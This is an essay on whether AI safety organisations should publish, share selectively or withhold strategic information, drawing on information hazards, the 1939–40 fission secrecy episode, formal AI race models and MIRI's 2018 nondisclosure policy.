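# Whether AI safety organisations should share or withhold sensitive strategic information

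## What safety groups hold back, and why one insight can lead to others

Organisations that work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often learn things that could help others make AI safer but could also help someone build dangerous AI sooner. They then have to choose whether to publish what they know, tell a few people they trust, or keep it to themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made this choice a public issue in 2018, when it decided to keep its results private by default. The choice matters more to people who think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could come soon and do catastrophic damage. They have to worry that careless publication will bring AGI closer, and also that secrecy will keep safety results from people who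 could use them. People who think AGI is far off or will be harmless have little reason to withhold anything.

"Safety organisation" is a loose term that covers nonprofits such as MIRI and companies founded with a stated safety aim, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which now train some of the most capable AI models in the world. It also covers outside evaluators such as METR, which test other people's models for dangerous abilities, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. These groups risk different things by sharing information. A company sells products that its research improves, while an evaluator depends on the goodwill of the developers whose models it tests.

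Much of what safety groups know is strategic information, meaning knowledge that would change what others in AI choose to do. Some of it consists of research insights, such as a training method or an explanation of why models behave as they do. It also includes forecasts and plans, such as an estimate of when AGI will exist or a description of how somebody might build it. Company staff, and evaluators who see models before release, know how far a developer has got, from which a rival could learn what is possible and how fast it must move to keep up. Strategic information also includes incident reports, which describe safeguards that failed or systems that did something their developers had forbidden. Other developers can use these reports to fix their own systems, but attackers can also use them to find methods to try.

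The danger is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom argues that this information can be much less detailed than the blueprint or genetic sequence of a lethal virus that people tend to picture. The general idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes merely demonstrating that something can be done is enough to prompt others to attempt it.

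An idea can be dangerous to discuss even if it is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of possible methods to search through, and anyone who points out the most promising ones shortens that search. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. It also makes secrecy difficult, because a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea draws attention to it.

In AI safety, a version of the problem arises from the safety work itself. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safe or controllable they are, and a capability spillover is a gain in capabilities that results from safety work. Spillovers can happen because researchers usually have to understand a system better to make it do what its designers intend, and that understanding is just as useful to someone who only wants a more capable system.

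Organisations also have reasons to withhold information that are unrelated to public safety, and Bostrom's list of hazards includes two of them. A firm faces an intellectual property hazard when a competitor might obtain what it knows, and an embarrassment hazard when disclosure would damage its reputation. Both are real risks to the firm, but neither gives anyone else a reason to want the information withheld. These motives lead to the same silence as concern about public danger, and one document can easily involve all three. An account of a failed safeguard, for example, may show attackers what to do, help competitors and embarrass the company. Bostrom warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. He does give embarrassment some weight, citing a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee in which members voiced less dissent once they knew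 that transcripts of their meetings would be published. Candour inside an organisation may therefore need some privacy, but this is a much narrower argument for secrecy than the claim that outsiders would misuse the facts.

### The physicists of 1939 and 1940

Scientists have faced this choice before. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who foresaw nuclear weapons, tried to keep the relevant discoveries quiet. MIRI had the researcher Katja Grace study his story to find out whether it was true and held lessons for AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and cautions that nobody had vetted them separately.

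Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus, in this case uranium, after a neutron strikes it. If each split frees more than one new neutron on average, these can split further nuclei and start a chain reaction. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of an element that would sustain one. He had taken out a secret British patent on the idea, and some British physicists suspected him of wanting money. News of fission reached him in New York in January 1939. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), which reconstructs the episode from the participants' papers, reports that Szilard urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" In Szilard's kinder account, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility,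 while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

In early February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory in Paris was working on fission, that a bomb might be possible and that he might later send a cable proposing silence. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing but had asked *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons released per fission, so Szilard and his friends tried to keep it out of print. They proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but delay the printing and circulate manuscripts among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr, despite his doubts, and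 a rival group in Washington agreed.

Joliot-Curie did not agree to withhold his results. Weart gives several reasons, most of them familiar from arguments about publishing AI research. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and he could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as he could tell, only two refugees supported. If others published first, his team might lose the credit, and with it the money for the nuclear power research it hoped to do. A mistaken press report had also persuaded the French that the essential facts were already public in America, and copies passed privately among four countries would probably reach Germany anyway. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Soon physicists in Britain and Germany had written to their governments. Weart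 holds that the paper set off official nuclear energy research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. MIRI says in its summary that the paper caused several powers to start weapons programmes, which is a stronger claim than Weart's evidence supports.

None of these discoveries alone showed how to build a bomb. Once physicists knew that fission frees neutrons, they asked how many. The number made a reactor look possible, and it turned out that a reactor could make a new explosive material. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons in a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Weart observes that Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to hold the paper back. Weeks later two physicists at Berkeley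 published the first step of the same process because they had not connected their work with fission. Even the person best placed to see a downstream discovery can miss it, where a downstream discovery is a later finding that an earlier shared insight made possible or brought forward.

Further insights can also come from readers who start with very little. In August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project that left out the most technical secrets. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what AI policy might learn from atomic spying, draws on the historian Michael Gordin to explain how the report still helped the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve, and its omissions hinted at which paths did not work. They also had spies to fill many of the gaps. Physics Today's *Openness and secrecy* (2012)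 describes nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had only their training to rely on. That autumn, they started from a published report and extrapolated into dangerous territory as far as their knowledge allowed.

Szilard had more success in 1940 than in 1939. The result that historians argue about most came in spring 1940, when Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The figure was low enough for graphite, a form of carbon, to be used as a reactor's moderator, the substance that slows neutrons down while absorbing almost none of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to suppress the number, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, finally asked him to keep it quiet. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg made a similar measurement and got a much higher value. The Germans gave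 up on graphite and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart suggests that the course of the war might conceivably have changed if they had been able to read Fermi's figure.

More recent work makes that look doubtful. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) goes back to the German reports and recalculates the measurements with modern data. Bothe's value for carbon's neutron absorption was 7.5 millibarns, against Fermi's 3.0 and a modern 3.15. Bothe had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons as everybody else, and his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. But Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen detected the boron within months. The German army knew about the impurity when it reviewed the project in February 1942, and it rejected carbon because purer material seemed practically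 impossible to make. The Americans made theirs from an exceptionally clean petroleum coke that an oil company in Pennsylvania happened to produce. Germany had no such coke, and its steelmakers badly needed the coke it did have.

If Park and colleagues are right, publication in 1940 would have told German physicists something they largely worked out for themselves in 1941 and could not use. The secrecy may even have done the Allies some harm. British reactor physicists also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice, and Weart thinks the American measurement could have sent their work in a different direction. According to MIRI, Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation" but may have made little difference, since that project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. This seems about right. Nobody in New York could have known about German coke supplies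 in the spring of 1940, so the secrecy could have been a sensible precaution even if it turned out to change nothing.

### A calculation with invented numbers

The reasoning behind such a decision is simple enough to write down. The numbers here are invented and only show how the parts of the reasoning fit together.

Suppose that a safety organisation has a result which, if published, would do 3 units of good by helping other people's safety work. There is a probability of 0.2 that some reader builds on it and so brings a dangerous result forward by *T* months, and each of those months costs 1 unit. The expected harm of sharing is then

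0.2 × *T* × 1

and the organisation should share if this comes to less than 3. With *T* at 12 months the expected harm is 2.4, and sharing wins. With *T* at 18 months it is 3.6, and withholding wins. The break-even point is 15 months. More generally, for a gain *G*, a probability *q* of a dangerous downstream discovery and a cost *c* for each month, sharing is right when *G* > *q* × *T* × *c*.

A six-month change in one estimate therefore reverses the answer, and a modest change in the other can reverse it back. A holder who thinks that *T* is 18 but puts *q* at 0.15 rather than 0.2 expects a harm of 2.7 and publishes. No one can estimate either quantity that precisely. Knowing *q* would require foreseeing discoveries that nobody has made. *T* depends on when somebody else would have got there unaided, which is hard to know because those who are close may also be keeping quiet.

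The physicists of 1939 got both wrong. Weart says that only Paris and Columbia were doing experiments to look for neutrons from fission, but Fermi and the French believed that laboratories everywhere were, which would make *T* very short and silence pointless. They also thought a bomb improbable, and they were right about the kind they had in mind, which would have used tons of natural uranium. Their estimate left out plutonium and the separation of the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily, because no one had yet seriously considered either.

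Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, compiled a digest of writings on information hazards. *T* reflects what the digest calls "counterfactual rarity", which depends on how many other people already have the information or soon will. When rarity is low, the argument that someone else will find the information anyway is a good one. If others are two months behind, then *T* is at most 2, the expected harm in the example is at most 0.4, and the organisation should publish. But the argument depends on estimating rarity accurately, and the digest warns readers against assuming that something is widely known because they know it themselves.

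The formula also leaves out the fact that an organisation can publish next year what it withholds today, but cannot take back what it has published. This favours waiting when the estimates are poor, provided that someone returns to the question. But secrecy also does harm that no calculation about a single result will capture. Outsiders cannot correct mistakes they never see, and talented people stay away from a field that looks empty. According to one essay in the digest, groups stay secretive long after secrecy has stopped helping, because its benefits are visible at once while its harms build up slowly.

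An organisation can also share a result selectively. Suppose *T* is still 18, and showing the result only to a few trusted laboratories preserves 2 of the 3 units of benefit and cuts the probability of a dangerous discovery to 0.05. The expected harm falls to 0.9, leaving a net gain of 1.1, which is better than either publication or silence. This is roughly what Szilard proposed. Fermi, Bohr and the French doubted that the probability would stay small once manuscripts were travelling between countries, and that is still the right objection to raise. Rivals may also change their behaviour in response to what they learn, which can be studied with formal models of races.

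### When any one holder can publish

So far the example has had one organisation making one decision. Often several hold the same information, and any of them can release it. Suppose that publication would in fact be a mistake, that ten holders each weigh the matter honestly, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 65%. For *n* holders who each err with probability *p*, it is

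1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a paper of the same name. The act happens too often, although nobody in the example is reckless or ill-intentioned, because the outcome depends on the judgement of whichever holder is most optimistic. Even if all ten take more care and halve their error rate to 5%, the chance that someone publishes is still 40%.

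The formula assumes that the holders err independently, which makes the argument look stronger. People who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. To the extent that they do, the figure falls from 65% back towards 10%, but when a mistake does happen, everybody makes it.

Corey Wood, who wrote most of the digest for Nonlinear, took the curse as a reason for more openness, since if the information will get out regardless, one may as well release it oneself. His colleague Florian Dorner replied that greater openness would probably make people more likely to reveal hazards. Dorner's position seems stronger, because a 65% chance that somebody publishes still leaves a 35% chance that nobody does, and even an inevitable release does less harm the later it comes.

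Joliot-Curie's decision fits the pattern in part. His laboratory alone undid a restraint that physicists in three other countries had been ready to accept. But he was also protecting his priority and his funding, so the decision was not purely an honest error of judgement, and the formula does not account for interests. Fermi's case is more instructive. He thought secrecy was wrong, but in March 1939 he agreed to hold back the Columbia papers because, as he put it, this was a democracy and he would abide by the majority. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg similarly recommend that a holder who is alone in wanting to act should take the others' reluctance as evidence that he may be wrong.

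Secrecy finally worked in America when individual holders no longer decided for themselves what to release. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a committee of the National Research Council to ask journal editors to send him any paper on fission before they printed it. His committee released the harmless ones and passed the rest to a limited number of researchers. It promised authors eventual publication with the original date, which addressed their worry about credit. Within weeks the scheme covered American fission research, without government involvement. Such a scheme can also withhold too much, because if any single reviewer can block a paper, the most fearful one decides. It can also outlive its purpose. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian of nuclear secrecy describes how the physicists' self-censorship,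 which its founders had expected to be temporary, gradually became the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

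## What formal models say about sharing in a race

A developer that learns how far its rivals have got may change how carefully it works, even if it learns nothing technical. Game theorists study this with models of a race in which each developer can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The strategic information in these models is mostly who is ahead and by how much. Whether knowing this makes the race more dangerous depends on whether a model assumes that the leader is certain to win, and whether it assumes that rivals can respond to what they see each other doing.

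### If the leader is certain to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the simplest model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c*, meaning its skill at building AI, is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

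A team values its own success at 1, a disaster caused by any team at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues compare three levels of information: teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's.

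When everybody's capability is public, the leader's choice depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can still win if it cuts its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The two options are equally good when

*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ / *e*

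The leader chooses this safety level, up to a maximum of 1, because less safety would add needless risk and more would give the runner-up a reason to overtake the leader.

If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and so accepts a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up could win by dropping its own safety level to 0.2, but its expected payoff would be 0.2 whether it did so or stood aside, because it values the leader's success half as much as its own. Had the leader chosen 0.6, the runner-up could have won with a safety level of 0.4, for a payoff of 0.4 rather than the 0.3 it would get by standing aside. At the same enmity, the leader could choose complete safety with a lead of 0.5, but its safety level would be 0.1 with a lead of 0.05.

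For two teams, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing have no reason to think they are behind, and they all choose the same safety level, μ/(*en*) for *n* teams, again capped at 1. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), with the same cap, so weak teams take the most risk. But a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker, which soon becomes unlikely as the range of capabilities widens. When capabilities are public, the race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, however capable they are. This is why doubling μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk to a quarter in the fourth column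 of the table but only to about half in the last.

Armstrong and colleagues describe the extra danger as an information hazard and say in their abstract that it grows with what teams know about each other. Their formulas support a narrower claim. It is always safest for teams to know nothing about their own or each other's progress, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both μ and enmity are low, as in the bottom row. A safety organisation is unlikely to be able to bring about such complete ignorance, since its silence does not stop a company from learning about its own progress. In practice, the choice is between private and public knowledge, shown in the last two columns, and which is safer varies.

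The paper also recommends sharing technologies and discoveries to build trust and reduce enmity, and it concedes that secrecy about capabilities can hinder trust. But sharing a discovery with the runner-up may also shorten the lead. If sharing halves both the enmity and the lead, Δ/*e* stays the same and sharing does not reduce the risk.

### If the leader can still lose

In the 2013 model the smallest advantage in score settles the race. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), call this assumption extreme and replace it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, present the finished model, by the same three researchers. If two developers have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

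1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably the developer with the higher score wins. At *m* = 0, each developer has an even chance of winning. A developer whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 77% at *m* = 6 and 98% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

This change can reverse the answer. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, making everyone's capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private when *m* is above 6, and safer when it is below 6. When luck plays a large part, two developers who learn they are level gain little by dropping their precautions, and they still bear the full risk of a disaster. Developers who learn they are far apart compete less. If capabilities are private, a weak developer never learns that it has no real chance of winning, so it keeps taking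 risks.

The likely value of *m* for AI depends on how people expect to build it. If applying more computing power to known methods is enough, a lead in resources should be decisive, and Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that developers would reduce the risk by obscuring their progress. If building it still requires new ideas, openness about capabilities is safer. Developers act on what they believe *m* to be, so forecasts can matter as much as the facts. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may by itself raise the risk.

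The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use support their model less well than the algebra does. In the race for intercontinental missiles, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass production in 1957, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing what it had. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned of its lead, which fits poorly with the idea that rivals relax once they know that one is far ahead. The number of missiles is also weak evidence of how carefully either country built them.

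In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI laboratories regularly published their capabilities results and still invested in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model would predict. Uncertainty about the route to advanced AI could explain this, but so could the recruitment benefits of publishing, or a belief that such AI was still far away. They also caution against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

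### If rivals can watch and respond

In both of these models, each developer chooses its safety level once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously adjust their development speed, from a full pause to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate that neither firm controls, and there is a risk of disaster once the more advanced firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge. In the basic version, each firm always sees the other's capabilities.

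Seeing a rival's progress makes restraint possible in a case where the 2013 model has none. In that model, two evenly matched teams take no precautions, because Δ, the gap between their capabilities, is zero. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two evenly matched firms can keep their capabilities from outpacing safety knowledge, because each would see the other speed up and could respond. This is an equilibrium only if the risk of disaster is high enough. When the risk is low, both firms race even though each can see the other's progress.

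Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys them. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as this delay grows, because a firm that breaks away can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. If safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of development, for example, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

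The one-shot models cannot capture this reason for openness about capabilities, which applies even when a lead is decisive. It depends on rivals being able to slow down and speed up in response to each other. If they can, revealing how far a company has got helps the others check that it is holding back. But if rivals have already committed to a final sprint, they may learn from the same disclosure that they are close enough to gain by cutting corners.

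### Openness about what?

The race models treat information as a single quantity, while Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considers different kinds of openness separately. He worries most about openness of scientific ideas and source code. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and the race becomes closer. A leader with a comfortable margin could stop for six months to finish the work needed to control its system, or accept a safeguard that makes the system slower, but in a close race either choice could lose it the lead. More competitors also make it more likely that one will go ahead without safeguards.

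Ideas published long before the dangerous stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness does less harm, and a project could start open and close later. Bostrom points out that planning to close later would remove one attraction of openness, which is that it commits a developer to sharing the benefits of advanced AI.

He treats data much like science and code, with the added problem of users' privacy. Many data sets serve one application and are of little use for general research, so sharing them should affect a race less.

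Bostrom generally favours openness about goals and governance. It helps projects whose aims appeal to many people, and rivals have less reason to put speed before safety when they expect to benefit from each other's success. In terms of the 2013 model, this openness lowers *e* without necessarily changing Δ.

He is less sure about openness on capabilities and expected progress. Such openness lets governments and the public prepare, and better forecasts of risk could bring more investment in safety, but he also cites the 2013 result that such knowledge can intensify a race. The later models weaken this objection for uncertain races and rivals who can respond to each other, so the case for this kind of openness is now somewhat stronger than he made it.

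The case for sharing is clearest for safety techniques. Bostrom calls openness about them "unambiguously good", provided that it does not reveal too much else. He suspects that outsiders help more with safety than with performance, because developers get frequent evidence of what their system can do but can easily deceive themselves about whether it is safe. An unusually altruistic group might think that outsiders would only dilute its concern for safety, but Bostrom notes that most groups will think they are unusually altruistic whether or not they are, so this is a convenient excuse for secrecy.

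### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Apart from its effect on a race, published research can help both people who want to misuse AI and people who want to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask which group gains more. They leave aside accidents, military instability and the ordinary benefits of science.

They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge without publication, by discovering it themselves or from one another, and whether attackers can use it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and further expertise. The people who gain most can apply a result but could not have discovered it. What a researcher releases therefore affects who benefits. An insight helps experts who had nearly reached it, code helps people with less skill, and a trained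 model helps people who could not afford to train one.

Defenders may already have the knowledge too, and large technology companies often do. If they do not, the value of telling them depends on how many people will work on a defence, whether an effective defence exists, and how much it costs to put in place. These factors vary widely between fields. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Knowing how to enrich uranium does not help anyone build a better shelter.

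Defensive knowledge can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this transferability. For instance, an attacker can run machine-written text through a system built to detect it and publish only the text it misses.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject one common defence of publication, that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. If all researchers reason like this, they all publish, and each can blame the others. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. If others are two months behind, that is a good reason to publish when they are attackers, or rivals whom nobody can influence, but a much weaker one when they are colleagues who would also hold back if asked.

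Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosing software flaws does. Their main reason is that misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. The argument is convincing for impersonation and fake text, the uses that worried people in 2020, but weaker for AI that finds software flaws, because defenders can patch those. Their questions are more useful than their overall conclusion, because AI papers can differ greatly in how easily defenders can counter the misuse they enable.

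### Why competitors share, and whether a pact on safety would hold

Philosophers of science disagree about why scientists who compete with one another have long published their findings. Michael Strevens, in *Scientific Sharing* (2017), starts from the rule that whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, so a scientist who shares findings before the race is over helps rivals win it. Yet everyone may do better if everyone shares, because discoveries come sooner. Strevens argues that scientists would therefore be willing to sign a social contract that required sharing. But each signatory would still be tempted to read the others' results and hide their own, so the contract needs some enforcement, even if only the disapproval of colleagues.

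Remco Heesen, in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017), replies that credit alone is often enough to motivate sharing. ("Communism" is the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the norm that scientific findings belong to everybody.) Scientists also earn credit for intermediate findings, and one who withholds such a finding may lose the credit to somebody else.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works and where it stops working. Two equally fast laboratories are working towards a final discovery, and one has just made an intermediate finding worth 1 unit of credit. If the final discovery is also worth 1, publishing brings 1 for the finding plus an even chance of the final discovery, or 1.5 on average. If the laboratory keeps quiet, it has an even chance of completing the final discovery before its rival makes the intermediate finding, in which case it gets credit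 for both. Otherwise the rival publishes the finding, and the two compete evenly for the final discovery. Keeping quiet therefore brings 1.25 on average, less than publishing. But if the final discovery is worth 4, publishing brings 3 and keeping quiet brings 3.5, so the laboratory does better by keeping quiet.

AGI would be an extremely large final prize, so credit can't be relied on to keep companies sharing research that leads towards it. Credit should work better for safety findings, which earn their authors a reputation and usually give the company less of a commercial lead. Bostrom observes that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, which gives companies a self-interested reason to allow it.

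Developers also have a direct interest in one another's safety, because a rival's disaster would harm them too. Suppose two developers each have an even chance of winning and a safety level of 0.8, and enmity is 0.5. If the first gives the second a technique that raises its safety to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the first gains 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.025, because it would rather lose to a safe rival than to a dangerous one. If the second gives back an equally good technique, the first gains another 0.05. At an enmity of 1, giving brings no benefit, but each side still gains by receiving. Developers therefore have a self-interested reason to agree to share safety findings. As with Strevens's contract, the bitterest rivals gain from such a pact only if the others keep to it.

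The case for sharing weakens quickly when a finding also improves capabilities. With the same numbers, the giver loses by sharing if the technique raises the rival's chance of winning by more than about 7 percentage points. At an enmity of 0.9, a rise of less than one point is enough. Outsiders who do not care which company wins would still want the technique shared, because it makes the eventual winner safer on average. A company that withholds it is then safety hoarding, which means keeping useful safety research private for its own advantage and not because publication would be dangerous.

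But this calculation holds everybody's precautions fixed, which may be wrong. In the 2013 model, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. The leader in the earlier example had a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.4. If it gives the runner-up a finding that adds 0.05 to the runner-up's capability, the lead falls to 0.15 and the leader's safety level to 0.3. Outsiders then also have a reason to want the finding withheld, unless its benefit to safety is larger than this loss. If the finding goes to the leader alone, the lead grows to 0.25 and the leader's safety level can rise to 0.5. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leader for a related reason, to stop capable developers from neglecting safety when the losers of a race can also cause a disaster. The drawback is that the leading company becomes harder to catch, whatever its aims.

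Competition can cancel out the safety benefit of even a finding that has no effect on capabilities. Suppose that a shared technique gives both developers 0.1 of safety without slowing them down. The runner-up faces the same choice as before, so the leader still ends up at a safety level of 0.4. It drops 0.1 of the precautions that were slowing it down and goes faster. In this example, the leader becomes safer only if the technique supplies more than 0.2, the safety level that the runner-up would have chosen anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster progress in safety makes mutual restraint possible under more conditions, although racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

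A pact on safety findings is therefore most useful when it comes with some agreement about speed, and when somebody can tell which findings would also help a competitor. The developer that made a finding knows most about whether it would, but also has the strongest motive to exaggerate the danger of sharing it. If each member decides alone, the unilateralist's curse applies as well. Bostrom suggests a trusted neutral third party to monitor progress at different organisations and help settle disagreements. Such a body could also receive findings that members are unsure about sharing and decide who should see them, much as Breit's committee did for fission papers in 1940, but it would have to know much about each company's unpublished work.

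## MIRI's decision to keep its research private, 2018

In November 2018, MIRI published *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, which gave its reasons for no longer publishing most of its research. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote the post with help from several colleagues. Under the new policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", most results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI sold no products, so it had less of a commercial motive for secrecy than a company in a race would have.

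MIRI was already cautious before the new policy. In the same post, Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalls that it tried "paranoidly" to make sure one of its theories wasn't dangerous before releasing it. But MIRI had previously released results unless somebody found a reason to withhold them, and the new policy made withholding the default.

### Research meant to reduce confusion

MIRI works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. By its own account, it took this up around 2003, after its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, stopped believing that greater intelligence brings greater morality. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how a system can reason about a world that it is a small part of. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a new programme that involved more engineering. Most of the research that the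 policy kept private came from this programme.

Soares described the aim of both kinds of research as "deconfusion", meaning the ability to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 had no good answer to this, but an ordinary student today can learn one because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts. Soares thought that people who talked about "aiming" a powerful AI at a goal were still as confused as the mathematicians of 1700 were about infinity.

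Logical induction, the theory Salamon had in mind, is an example of what MIRI counted as progress. It is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It was not useful to programmers, and Soares did not expect it to be. He valued it because a few years earlier nobody could have written down a theory of how to do this, even in principle.

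In the new programme, MIRI looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks through many small adjustments. It hoped to find equally general methods whose workings people could understand from the start. Its staff tested their ideas by building software, much of it in the programming language Haskell. The public learned little more, though Soares added that nobody involved expected the research to end soon.

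### Soares's reasons

Soares says he is only describing how he thinks about the decision, and that his reasons need not persuade every rational person in his position. His first reason is that nobody can tell in advance which other ideas an insight will make possible. He illustrates this with two examples from mathematics.

Interval arithmetic is a way of keeping track of error. An ordinary program takes a number and returns its square root. A program that uses interval arithmetic takes a lower and an upper bound, say 1.96 and 2.25, and returns bounds on the square root, here 1.4 and 1.5. The method takes careful thought to work out and doesn't make any calculation faster. The only reason to use it is to be sure that the error is no larger than assumed. If MIRI's research led to insights of this kind, MIRI should share them as widely as possible.

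Probability theory was central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms, even though it can't by itself tell a cat from a dog and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. A theory of alignment might likewise open new directions for people who only wanted more capable AI. Soares could not say whether MIRI's insights would have this effect, and since it might take five or ten years to see where an idea led, he favoured caution and "potentially very long delays".

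The benefits of publishing are as hard to predict as the dangerous discoveries that might follow from it. An outsider who read about a half-understood idea might have found a use for it in safety that MIRI had missed. Soares treats unforeseen harms as a reason for delay but says much less about unforeseen benefits. A small institute that keeps its results private also has few people to work out where an idea leads during the delay.

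Soares's next reason was that the prospect of publication inhibited researchers' thinking. Many of them, including Soares, noticed that they flinched from having an idea if they had not yet worked out whether it could help to build dangerous AI. Working that out took effort, so they usually hadn't. They were in effect limiting themselves to ideas that were obviously safe to share with everybody, and he suspected that most of the deep ideas were not among these. MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everybody understood that nothing would get out without a long and irritating process. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there.

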